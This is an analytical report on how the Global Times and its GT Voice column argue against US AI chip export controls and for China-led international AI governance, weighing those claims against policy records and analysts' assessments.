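# Global Times editorials and GT Voice columns on US AI controls and AI governance

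## What are Global Times editorials and GT Voice, and who speaks through them?

The Global Times is a Chinese daily tabloid on international affairs, with a Chinese and an English edition. It belongs to the press group of the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Chinese edition began in 1993 as a weekly and attracted readers with nationalist coverage of foreign news. The English edition launched on 20 April 2009, as part of a government campaign to compete with foreign media for readers overseas. It was milder at first and ran interviews with Chinese dissidents, but later came to match the Chinese edition. Both editions have commented on US restrictions on AI chips since Washington introduced them in 2022. The paper gives its own view in unsigned editorials and publishes economic commentary in a separate column called GT Voice.

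Hu Xijin edited the paper from 2005 until December 2021 and made it notorious for its combative tone. In 2013 Hu collected some of his Global Times editorials in a book, so in those years at least some of the unsigned texts had an author whom readers could name. Two people now share the leadership. Fan Zhengwei, born in 1980, has been president and party secretary since December 2021, and Wu Qimin is editor-in-chief. (Some English-language references print "Wu Yimin", which looks like a slip in transcribing the Chinese name.)

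Global Times does not name the writers of its current editorials. Although it is a party newspaper, its editorials are not necessarily government statements. When an interviewer asked Hu whether officials had ever ordered an editorial, he answered, "I can't say never. But rarely." China Digital Times, a site that follows Chinese media and censorship, excerpted the exchange. In its *Original Source* note on the paper, the Washington think tank CSIS ranks it below the People's Daily in authority.

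### Telling the formats apart

The byline "By Global Times" doesn't reliably identify an editorial, because it also appears on interviews with foreign guests, ministry statements relayed without comment, and most GT Voice columns. The headline is more reliable, because in English an editorial's headline ends with a colon and the words "Global Times editorial". In October 2024 the paper's opinion page led with one editorial, the Global Times' *Contrast between EU decision-making and Paris Motor Show is thought-provoking* (2024), and listed twelve more from the previous three weeks. The paper had posted all twelve between a few minutes before midnight and 1:30 a.m. Their subjects included NATO, the European Union, the Chinese economy and the United Nations. None of the thirteen headlines mentions AI or chips, which suggests that the technology dispute takes up a small share of the paper's editorials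 in an ordinary month.

The same page also covered AI in other formats. Zeng Yi wrote a signed opinion piece praising China's plan to help other countries build AI capacity. Liu Rui drew a cartoon of the United States stuck behind its own "small yard, high fence", the phrase US officials used for strict controls on a short list of technologies. Neither commits the newspaper to a position as an editorial does. The page also ran unsigned pieces without the editorial tag, which a reader who goes by the byline alone will mistake for editorials. They included an attack on US claims about Chinese hacking and a series of admiring interviews with foreign scholars of China.

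News reports need more careful reading, because the paper can use them to make much the same case as its commentary while attributing it to other people. The usual sign is a headline that ends in ": experts". A recent example is the Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), which staff reporters built around Chinese experts' views of the congressional questioning of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the US chip designer Nvidia. A week earlier, Hu Yuwei and Liu Yang's *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (2026), a long report in the paper's "In-Depth" section, had a headline with the same ending, which attributed the verdict "doomed to fail" to "experts".

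Some reports of this kind are less one-sided. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reported analysts' view that tighter controls could partly constrain China's access to computing power. Tao also cited a CNBC report that the gap between leading Chinese and US models could widen through 2027. The Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) is at the other extreme, with two paragraphs that only relay remarks by a spokesperson for MOFCOM, China's Ministry of Commerce.

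GT Voice is easier to recognise, because the column's name opens the headline. It is at least five years old, because a GT Voice column about Australia and the United States appears on a copy of the paper's home page captured in September 2021 by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. The column's index for the second half of 2025, the Global Times' *GT Voice* (2025), shows a new column late in the evening from Sunday to Thursday, with few gaps. Of more than eighty columns between the end of July and mid-December, all but two carry the byline "By Global Times" or a misprint of it. The other two, one on India and one on South Korea, are signed by Wang Jiamei. The index also includes ordinary opinion pieces, which are signed by economists and staff writers and don't carry the GT Voice label.

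Most of the columns are about trade, with topics such as tariffs, electric cars, green energy, ports and the Chinese market's appeal to Europe, South Korea or India. Only about a dozen of the eighty deal mainly with chips or AI. They tend to follow the news closely. On 27 August 2025 the subject was a proposed US framework for AI chip exports, on 28 August it was Nvidia's quarterly results, and on 15 September it was why Chinese companies were choosing local chips. The Global Times' *GT Voice* (2025) index for the previous winter has a similar mix, including columns on the "chip blockade" and on open-source AI after the Chinese company DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention.

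The Global Times' *Stock Market's Reaction to Nvidia's Results a Reminder for Washington* (2025), published on 28 August, is a fair example of how the unnamed writers work. It starts with a headline from the American magazine Fortune that Nvidia had beaten expectations but its shares fell because it had sold no H20 chips to customers based in China. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US rules. The writer then takes figures and quotations from CNN, Reuters and CNBC, adds a Chinese research firm's estimate of the size of the domestic market, and ends with a lesson for "US political elites" about the cost of export controls. Nearly all the facts come from Western business news, and the Global Times adds the interpretation. Columns written this way are quick to produce and their figures are fairly easy to check, though checking them does not reveal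 what the writer left out.

### How the texts travel

Few people outside China read the Global Times as a newspaper. They are more likely to come across its texts elsewhere. The paper sends some editorials abroad as press releases through PR Newswire, a paid distribution service, and other Chinese bodies repost its work. In January 2026, the US government approved conditional sales of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20. Two days later, the Shanghai government's information office (SHIO) posted the paper's editorial, *US' conditional sales of H200 AI chips mirror China's technological self-reliance* (2026), on its English website with a link to a Chinese version. The website of CCPIT, China's official trade promotion council, has also carried a Global Times news report on chip rules. Some reposts have no official connection. For instance, a pan-African news blog republished the August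 2025 Nvidia column in full.

Commercial outlets also carried the H200 editorial. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, relayed it on 14 January, and an investing app translated it into English as Wallstreetcn's *The U.S. "Allows" H200, Reflecting China's Technological Self-Reliance and Strength* (2026), under a summary written by the app's AI. This version makes recognisably the same argument as the Shanghai one, that Washington wants to hold back China's AI without pushing China into a technological leap of its own. The headlines differ in tone. "Conditional sales" is neutral, while the inverted commas around "allows", apparently carried over from the Chinese, mock the idea that China needed permission.

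An older text suggests the same. In October 2022 the Chinese edition ran a piece on the first chip controls, which Watching America, a site that translates foreign commentary about the United States, published as the Global Times' *Facing the 'Dark Skies and Mountainous Terrain' of American Technological Hegemony* (2022). The site credits it to "Editorial", a label that may not match the paper's own category. The writer addresses Chinese readers about "our" microchip industry and the need to find a way forward for it, while the English GT Voice columns on the same subject usually address Washington or American business. The comparison is only suggestive because these are different pieces from different years, but someone who reads only the English texts may miss how much of the Chinese commentary is advice to China.

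Readers also encounter the Global Times through foreign newspapers, which quote it selectively. In a November 2023 report on Nvidia's new chips for China, the Taipei Times (2023) cited the Global Times in a few lines about American companies' search for "workarounds". Readers would need to check the original headline before treating such excerpts as the paper's editorial position.

### The US controls, 2022 to 2026

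Companies train a large AI model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and they need the same kind of chips whenever the finished model answers a user. A shortage therefore limits both how strong a model a company can build and how many customers it can serve. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Opponents of chip sales to China often quote this remark, as does *The H20 Problem*, a paper from IFP, a US think tank that wants stricter controls.

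Late in the summer of 2022, US officials ordered Nvidia to stop selling China the A100 and H100, then its best AI chips, without a licence. The first general rules came on 7 October, according to a timeline by the hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus. Nvidia had meanwhile designed two slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked this workaround by capping a chip's computing power per unit of area. Companies could still ship some chips with a licence, in what analysts called a "gray zone". Nvidia responded with the H20, which kept most of the newest features but had less computing power, the Taipei Times reported at the time.

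In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could buy, to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. GT Voice had attacked the idea a month earlier, based on a Wall Street Journal report. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

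By then the administration had already stopped exports of the H20 to China by requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of $5.5 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that sales could resume, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, a guide to the controls. *Back to the Future*, by the consultancy Rhodium Group, interprets the reversal as a change in policy and not only a concession to Nvidia. It describes an attempt to return to the approach from before October 2022, when Washington let China buy chips as long as they stayed some way behind the best, and to give up the later aim of freezing China at a fixed level.

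On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20's security. The GT Voice writer did not mention the summons when discussing the chip's "security risks" four weeks later. In August Washington agreed to let the sales go ahead if Nvidia handed over 15 percent of the revenue. The summons and the agreement are both dated in a timeline accompanying Caixin Global's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production for Chinese Market on Strong Demand* (2026).

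Washington's approval of the H200 on 13 January 2026 went further because it covered a stronger chip. But it limited the volume of sales and required a third-party laboratory to test the chips, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy*, ETO's study of the Chinese debate over whether to buy them.

The direction then changed again, and by early June 2026 the Commerce Department had moved to close what it called regulatory loopholes in the chip rules. A trade researcher objected in a Global Times interview that the measure treated companies differently merely because their headquarters were in China, which suggests that it targeted chips bought by Chinese companies' operations abroad. An industry source told Reuters that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips through the gap in the year it was open, according to the report that CCPIT reposted.

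The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 targets another way around the controls, in which a Chinese company rents computing power over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia, without owning the chips or bringing them into China. Under the rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a US licence to supply large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). The restriction also covers companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

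ChinaTechNews.com calls the rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), replaces the last two words with "American super intelligence technology". Hindustan Times reported in *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) that the Commerce Department announced the rule in the week of Donald Trump's visit to China, while the administration was divided over how freely Nvidia should sell abroad. On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten the controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

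## What do they argue against US chip controls, and does the evidence support it?

The January 2026 editorial on the H200 sale contains most of the paper's case against US chip controls, so it is a good text to check against the evidence. Its status as an editorial is slightly uncertain. It is unsigned and uses "we" for the newspaper, as editorials do, but the SHIO reprint credits only "Global Times", and Wallstreetcn labelled it a commentary.

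The Global Times argues that Washington attached discriminatory conditions to the chip sale because it wants to earn money in China while keeping the country's AI chips at least a generation behind. It says Washington still eased the ban because earlier bans had pushed Chinese companies into breakthroughs instead of stopping them. It also argues that such barriers eventually damage the country that builds them, and that complete "decoupling", a full separation of the two countries' technology industries, cannot work. It concludes that China should ignore the quarrels in Washington and keep developing its own chips. The evidence supports the paper's description of US policy better than its claims about cause and effect.

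### The terms of the H200 sale

The writer objects that Washington alone decides which exports go ahead, limits their quantity, restricts the supply chain and is reportedly preparing to "skim 25 percent of sales revenue". The writer also says Washington treats no other trading partner this way. The Chinese version compares taking a share of the revenue to plucking a goose as it flies past.

Law firms' guides to the rule confirm most of this. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department now reviews applications for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. Under the volume limit, according to Mayer Brown (2026), an exporter must certify that the total computing power it ships to China and Macau is less than half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. It must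 also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This second certification is presumably what the writer means by restrictions on the supply chain.

The 25 percent charge exists, but it is an import tariff, not a share of revenue. According to Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, the chips must be tested in the United States before they go to China, and the government collects the tariff when they enter the country. American data centres and start-ups are exempt, which if anything strengthens the complaint that the charge is aimed at China.

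The terms do single China out, but whether they are unfair depends on the reason for them, which the editorial does not discuss. Washington restricts advanced chips because it worries they will strengthen China's military, and that worry has some basis. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted chips, according to a headline in a Hoover Institution reading list. The claim that only China faces such rules is also less accurate now, because the remote-access rule extends licence requirements to five other countries, though only to stop diversion to China.

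The writer's account of Washington's motives is plausible too. In The Star's *Does Trump's Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026), Ray Wang of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis described the H200 decision as "calibrated containment", because the chip is less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell series and the Rubin chips that follow it. The American technology think tank ITIF supported the sales in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) as a chance to "keep China on the hook", but objected to the government's cut of the revenue because the cut would burden American chipmakers.

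But the editorial undersells the H200 by calling it "suboptimal" technology. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale* calls it a "previous-generation flagship" and cites an estimate by Georgetown University researchers that its processing performance is nearly ten times the previous ceiling for sales to China. The commentator also says that 99 percent of Chinese AI companies could use only the H20 or domestic chips over the previous two years. That figure looks rhetorical, but the commentary conveys how much Chinese developers stood to gain, which Global Times readers would not have learned from the paper.

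### What the controls cost American companies

The writer's argument that barriers backfire on the country that builds them combines two claims: American companies lose sales, and they lose the ability to innovate.

The lost sales are easy to document. Before the H20 ban, Nvidia earned $17 billion a year in China, or 13 percent of its revenue, according to China Daily's *Goal of high-tech self-reliance unchanged* (2025). By June 2026, the Washington think tank Brookings had concluded that American firms were out of China's AI chip market. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* also explains that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and that none of the chips had been sold by mid-May because Beijing objected. So Washington's bans cost Nvidia its H20 business in 2025, but Beijing was largely responsible for the lack of H200 sales in early 2026.

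There is much less evidence of lost innovation. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what could happen to American chipmakers if controls cut their revenue from China by 10, 25 or 50 percent, among other scenarios. Those percentages are assumptions, so the model can estimate how the damage would grow with lost sales but not how much damage controls have done. The August 2025 GT Voice column on Nvidia's results provides some evidence against the claim, since Nvidia had beaten expectations without those H20 sales. A company can beat expectations and still have less to spend on research than it otherwise would, but that is much less serious than the editorial's picture of domestic firms losing their vitality "in a closed environment".

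In GT Voice, an economic column, the August 2025 piece argues from business costs more than the editorials do, but others cite market news as evidence that China is winning. The Global Times' *US export restrictions strengthen China's resolve for innovation* (2024), a GT Voice column from 12 November, opens with a 6.84 percent rise in an index of Chinese semiconductor shares. A one-day rise is weak evidence of innovation. Investors may expect Chinese chipmakers to profit from state support, which the columnist mentions, or from the absence of American competitors. Another column, the Global Times' *Innovation helps China's chip industry defy US export curb* (2024), opens with advances in domestic production.

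*China's self-strengthening is the best response to all forms of containment* (2024), which the Global Times labelled an editorial, is from the same weeks but is more political. It begins with Chinese industry associations' declaration that US chips are "no longer safe and reliable" and the alarm this caused abroad. So GT Voice draws more on commercial evidence than the editorials do, but in these few examples it does not consistently focus on American businesses' losses.

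The most detailed arguments about business costs appear in the paper's news reports, which take them from American executives. In January 2025, a Global Times report on the diffusion rule quoted Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the software company Oracle, who called the rule one of the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry. An August 2023 article on the Global Times economy page cited a warning by Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, that the company would have little need for its planned Ohio factory complex if Washington tightened the rules again. These executives have no reason to help Beijing, which makes their claims more credible, but they had products to sell and were lobbying against the rules.

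### Did earlier bans produce Chinese breakthroughs?

The editorial cites Huawei's Ascend chips, domestic graphics processors and a new technical paper involving DeepSeek as proof that the bans "spurred intensive breakthroughs". Growth since then gives the claim some support. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a newsletter piece hostile to the Biden administration. In September, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba's chip subsidiary had announced the Zhenwu V900. The subsidiary claims roughly three times the performance of the previous model and plans mass production for early 2027.

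The DeepSeek example is weaker than the English text suggests. The reprinted text describes a training technique "to bypass GPU limits", which sounds like a way around the embargo. In the translation from Chinese, the technique gets around limits on GPU *memory*. Engineers face those limits on any chip, including the best American ones, although a shortage of good chips makes overcoming them more valuable.

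Several Western analysts also think the controls have strengthened Chinese chipmakers. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* predicts that cutting off American chips will push China to build its own and so weaken American leadership. Rhodium Group says the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Huawei's chairman has even thanked the United States, according to Morales's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry*, though the head of a sanctioned company has good reason to present the sanctions as a failure.

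It is hard to work out what would have happened without the bans. China was pursuing its own chips before October 2022, as the GT Voice column *China's pursuit of chip independence won't be distracted by external voices* shows. The column appeared in May 2021, seventeen months before the first general rules on AI chips, so those rules did not start the policy. But Washington had already restricted Huawei by then, so the column cannot show what China would have done with no controls at all. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* reaches a related conclusion, that selling chips to China is unlikely to create lasting dependence.

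Bans may still change how fast Chinese companies switch to domestic chips. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester said in Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* that the decision could slow that switch. If so, the earlier ban had been speeding it up. The controls probably accelerated a policy China already had, by giving its chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

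China's chip industry can also grow without catching up. *Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, from the US Council on Foreign Relations, describes the American lead in AI hardware as significant and "rapidly expanding", and China's own production as severely constrained. It puts the H200 at more than six times the power of the H20, then the best American AI chip available in China.

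BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* also applies the sixfold figure to Huawei's proposed chips, but its next sentence puts Huawei's best at 60 to 70 percent of the H200's capability. Both cannot be right, and the second figure is more specific, so it is the better guide to the gap with Huawei. By that figure, a single Huawei chip is not hopelessly far behind the H200, though the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best. Huawei's larger problem is quantity, since BISI estimates that it can make hundreds of thousands of chips while Nvidia makes millions.

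Chinese officials and executives have acknowledged the shortage. Premier Li Qiang and DeepSeek's chief executive have both publicly named the export controls as China's biggest constraint in AI, according to CFR. ETO found a similar admission in the People's Daily, the Global Times' parent, where a July 2025 interview mentioned chips that could not meet the needs of training models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Such admissions are uncommon in Chinese media, however. Exovera's *Chinese Views on BIS Licensing Requirements for NVIDIA H20 Chips* (2025), a survey of coverage of the April 2025 H20 ban, found frequent claims that the ban would spur domestic chip development and hurt Nvidia, but only a few reports that Chinese companies still relied on foreign chips.

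Chinese companies' purchases also suggest strong unmet demand for American chips. They reportedly bought hundreds of thousands through the gap closed in mid-2026. Quartz (2026) traced the gap to Washington's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the diffusion rule, and reported that the chips included Blackwells bought through overseas subsidiaries. The Commerce Department insisted that licence requirements had been in place since 2023, but companies may have thought the purchases were legal, so not all of this was necessarily smuggling. Other companies rent the chips instead. Megaspeed International, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers (McQue, 2026).

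This trade weakens the editorial's case. It suggests that domestic chips did not meet demand, and it means some Chinese progress under the controls may have depended on American hardware. It is also awkward for defenders of the controls, because it shows how much American hardware got through.

The most recent evidence comes from the Global Times itself. In Tao's news report of 30 November 2026, analysts conceded that tighter controls could have some effect. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". He blamed the high cost of large training clusters and named the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a remaining bottleneck. Ma Jihua, another analyst, said companies planning to run their models on H200s would have to revise their plans now that shipments of Nvidia's Hopper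 chips, which include the H200, had halted.

The same analysts were more optimistic about inference, or running finished models, than about training new ones. Chen Jing, of a technology strategy institute, said that chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks. Xiang expected China to match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Tao also reported that SMIC, a large Chinese chip manufacturer, had raised its monthly capacity from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers in a year. This increase of about 10 percent covers the company's total output, so it does not show how many advanced AI chips China can make.

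CNBC, in the forecast Tao relayed, predicted that the gap would widen because of both tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The forecast therefore cannot show how much of the gap is due to chips alone. Still, neither the forecast nor the analysts' remarks fit the editorial's claim that blocking no longer works.

### Why Washington eased the ban, and whether decoupling must fail

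The January editorial called Washington's decision to sell the H200 "an implicit acknowledgment" that it could no longer stop China's rise. ThePrint reports that Hu Xijin, the former editor of Global Times, attributed Trump's decision both to progress in Chinese chips and to Washington's concern about supplies of rare earths, minerals that China can withhold. BISI also thinks that restrictions on these minerals put pressure on Washington to soften its position. If a threat to mineral supplies helped bring about the sale, the sale is much weaker evidence that Chinese chips had made the ban pointless. The editorial doesn't mention rare earths as a reason, although that would also have reflected well on China's bargaining power.

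The claim that complete decoupling is "ultimately unworkable" is harder to test, because "complete" and "ultimately" are vague. In the narrower market for AI chips, events after January counted against it. Washington approved sales, Beijing held back purchases, and by the end of November Hopper shipments had stopped and the White House was talking about further controls. The trade in chips through other countries suggests that separation is hard to enforce. But when both governments want less of this trade, they can greatly reduce it, despite the "economic laws" the editorial cites.

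### Tightening, easing and the same conclusion

The most persistent argument in these texts is that pressure makes China stronger. In the November 2023 comment on Nvidia's new chips for China, the Global Times predicted that the controls would "inevitably force and accelerate" independent innovation. The Taipei Times called this text only "a commentary", so it may be an editorial, a GT Voice column or a signed opinion piece. The Global Times also argued that Washington would never close every loophole, comparing the effort to pushing down one end of a floating gourd only to see the other end bob up. The shipments of 2025 and 2026 support this prediction, which has held up better than most of the paper's others.

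Other arguments have changed with the rules. When Washington issued guidance in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate its controls, the Global Times news report *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025) centred on "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for US rules that bind companies abroad. Xinhua reported that the foreign ministry made the same complaint in its reply to the remote-access rule. The complaint fits these two measures better than it fits a simple export ban, because both affect what companies in other countries may do with chips they already have. The report on the Ascend guidance also quoted Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates as saying that the bans had forced China to go "full speed ahead" in chip manufacturing. The January 2026 editorial added a less familiar argument, that relaxing the controls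 was an admission of defeat.

Together these arguments cover any change in US policy. The Global Times treats the easing of a ban as an admission of failure and the tightening of one as a spur to Chinese innovation. It made the second argument in the June 2026 headline "Higher walls, stronger innovation", displayed beside its report on the closing of loopholes. Liu Rui's cartoon *US self-defeating curbs* (2026) made the same point in its title a week before the remote-access rule.

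The two readings are compatible in principle, since a ban could make Chinese companies stronger and officials in Washington could notice and give up. But then Global Times should treat the tightening later in 2026 as a sign that Washington had changed its mind or had never admitted failure. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* identified a similar mistake in 2023, when Chinese state media celebrated a Huawei phone with an advanced domestic chip as proof that sanctions had failed. Chinese progress can show that controls fall short of their designers' aims without showing that they are useless.

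The thesis is testable only if it makes predictions that could fail. If bans spur innovation, Chinese companies should adopt domestic chips faster after a ban than after a relaxation. The stopping and restarting of H20 sales in 2025 offers a rough test, but Beijing was also urging companies to buy local, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the controls have failed, Chinese models should not fall further behind as the rules tighten, and companies free to choose should often prefer Chinese chips. So far, the forecasts for 2027 and the demand for Nvidia's hardware abroad count against both predictions. If barriers ruin the country that builds them, American chipmakers should be losing their technical lead, but CFR thinks that lead is growing.

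Some analysts reject the common view that the controls have backfired. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that this view "gets the problem exactly backward" and that China's supposed acceleration is not what it appears. It names Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, among those who disagree and would remove all controls on memory chips and restrict only the most advanced technology.

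A more defensible version of the thesis would concede that the controls hurt China now. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls limit short-term access to the best technology but encourage a more urgent and better coordinated push for independence. Chinese chipmakers gain customers they could not have won from Nvidia, the added revenue pays for better chips, and programmers adapt their software to the new hardware. Tao mentions an open-source project that already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Huawei systems. Meanwhile, American companies lose income and influence. A Chatham House comment, republished by Wired-Gov as *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), likewise predicts that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

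Whether this counts as backfiring depends mainly on the time frame. If the next two or three years matter most in AI, a temporary shortage may be worth it to Washington even if it produces a strong competitor later, but that competitor matters more if the competition lasts for decades. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* allows for both concerns, accepting the security case for denying China the most advanced chips but not the idea that export restrictions are enough on their own. The long-term argument is weakest on the lithography bottleneck that Xiang described, because guaranteed customers will not help Huawei catch up at the frontier until Chinese factories can buy or build the necessary machines.

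## What kind of international AI governance do they argue for?

The Global Times wants governments to agree on AI rules through the United Nations and a new organisation that China has set up, and wants those rules to spread the technology as well as restrain it. Its main statement of this position is the editorial *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026), published on 18 July, hours after Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai. The newspaper also sent the text abroad as a press release that day.

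### Xi's speech and the paper's additions

The first two paragraphs report Xi's speech, in which he made four proposals that the writer groups under development, security, civilization and governance. Xi asked countries to keep AI innovation open, make sure AI stays "secure and controllable", encourage learning between civilizations, and improve global governance together. On the third, he said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations or the distinctiveness of national cultures, according to *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), a People's Daily article on China's role in AI governance.

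Most of the rest is the Global Times's own argument. The paper says that steam engines, textile machines and railways made the West rich but also drove the great powers to seize colonies for raw materials and markets, and that Asia, Africa and Latin America suffered as a result. It concludes that a technological revolution should be judged by "who reaps the benefits and who defines the rules", and that badly governed AI could become a new barrier to development.

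This comparison has some force, since countries without chips or trained engineers will depend on those that have them. But it applies to any country with a technological lead, including China, which the same editorial celebrates as being "at the forefront of AI technology". The editorial offers only China's stated intentions and aid projects as reasons to expect China to behave better.

The writer says China treats AI as a "public good", meaning loosely that everyone should share the benefits. Economists use the term more strictly, for something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person's use does not deplete. Xi had already spoken of "public goods on AI" in November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The editorial's remark that technology need not be a game for rich nations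 also adapts something Xi said at a G20 summit, which China Daily repeated in February 2025.

The editorial's example of a public good is DeepSeek, whose cheap open models have supposedly broken "the monopoly of discourse held by certain countries". Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines. Chinese open models are certainly popular. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), a Global Times staff investigation, cites a report by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in which they made up 41 percent of downloads, more than the American share. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says they are becoming the standard choice for countries in China's Belt and Road programme that want AI under their own control.

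Free models still require hardware, however. In a signed Global Times report, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) present Kimi K3 as the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about ten H200 chips. A poor country can run smaller models on ordinary computers, but it would still have to buy or rent computing power from someone else to run the strongest ones.

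### What the Chinese proposals would set up

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, is a statement of principles. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026), who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, lists fairness, inclusiveness, cooperation and respect for each country's own path of development. Xiao adds that governance should not become an instrument of "technological containment". US chip controls would violate that principle, which links the initiative to Global Times' case against them.

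The UN General Assembly resolution that the editorial credits to China is about capacity building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI. China Daily called it the first UN consensus document on the subject. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it recommends action but is not binding. As a follow-up, China and the UN Secretariat held a workshop in Shanghai for representatives of nearly 40 countries, according to Jiang's *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors*.

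The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most concrete proposal. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *WAICO* (2026). Xi had described its purpose as cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. People's Daily describes it as an intergovernmental body that follows the principles of the UN Charter and is open to every country.

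These descriptions suggest that WAICO would be a place to negotiate standards and organise assistance. Neither the editorial nor Science and Technology Daily mentions any power to inspect AI companies, license models or penalise members. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so WAICO could not impose rules on American companies without Washington's consent.

WAICO had 29 founding members, which left out more than 160 of the UN's 193 members. Science and Technology Daily names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as signatories but does not give the full list. The United States was apparently not a founder, since a GT Voice column two months later was still calling for the two largest AI powers to share a safety framework. Most of the countries WAICO is supposed to represent were not founders either. Science and Technology Daily justifies the organisation by citing a UN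 advisory body's finding that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, and at least 89 of those countries had not signed.

Some of the promised help is also modest. In the Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026), a set of signed expert comments, Hervé Azoulay of a French business school praises China's offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Divided evenly among those 118 countries, that is eight or nine places per country each year. Azoulay also lists planned AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN. The centres could matter more if China funds them well.

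### From the Paris summit to Shenzhen

In February 2025, before China had proposed an organisation of its own, the Global Times editorial *Hope Paris summit opens a new chapter in global AI cooperation* (2025) expressed hope for a summit hosted by France. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO that July. He warned that without coordination AI could become the exclusive domain of a few countries and companies, according to *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025). Two days after the speech, *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025), an editorial in another state newspaper, China Daily, presented WAICO as the latest in a series of Chinese proposals that began with the 2023 initiative.

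A Global Times editorial of May 2026, "Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation", raised the same worry. Its summary, shown beside the Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), warns against AI becoming any power's private property or "a tool for closed clubs". By July 2026 the complaint about exclusion had changed little since Li's speech, but the paper could now ask other countries to join an existing organisation.

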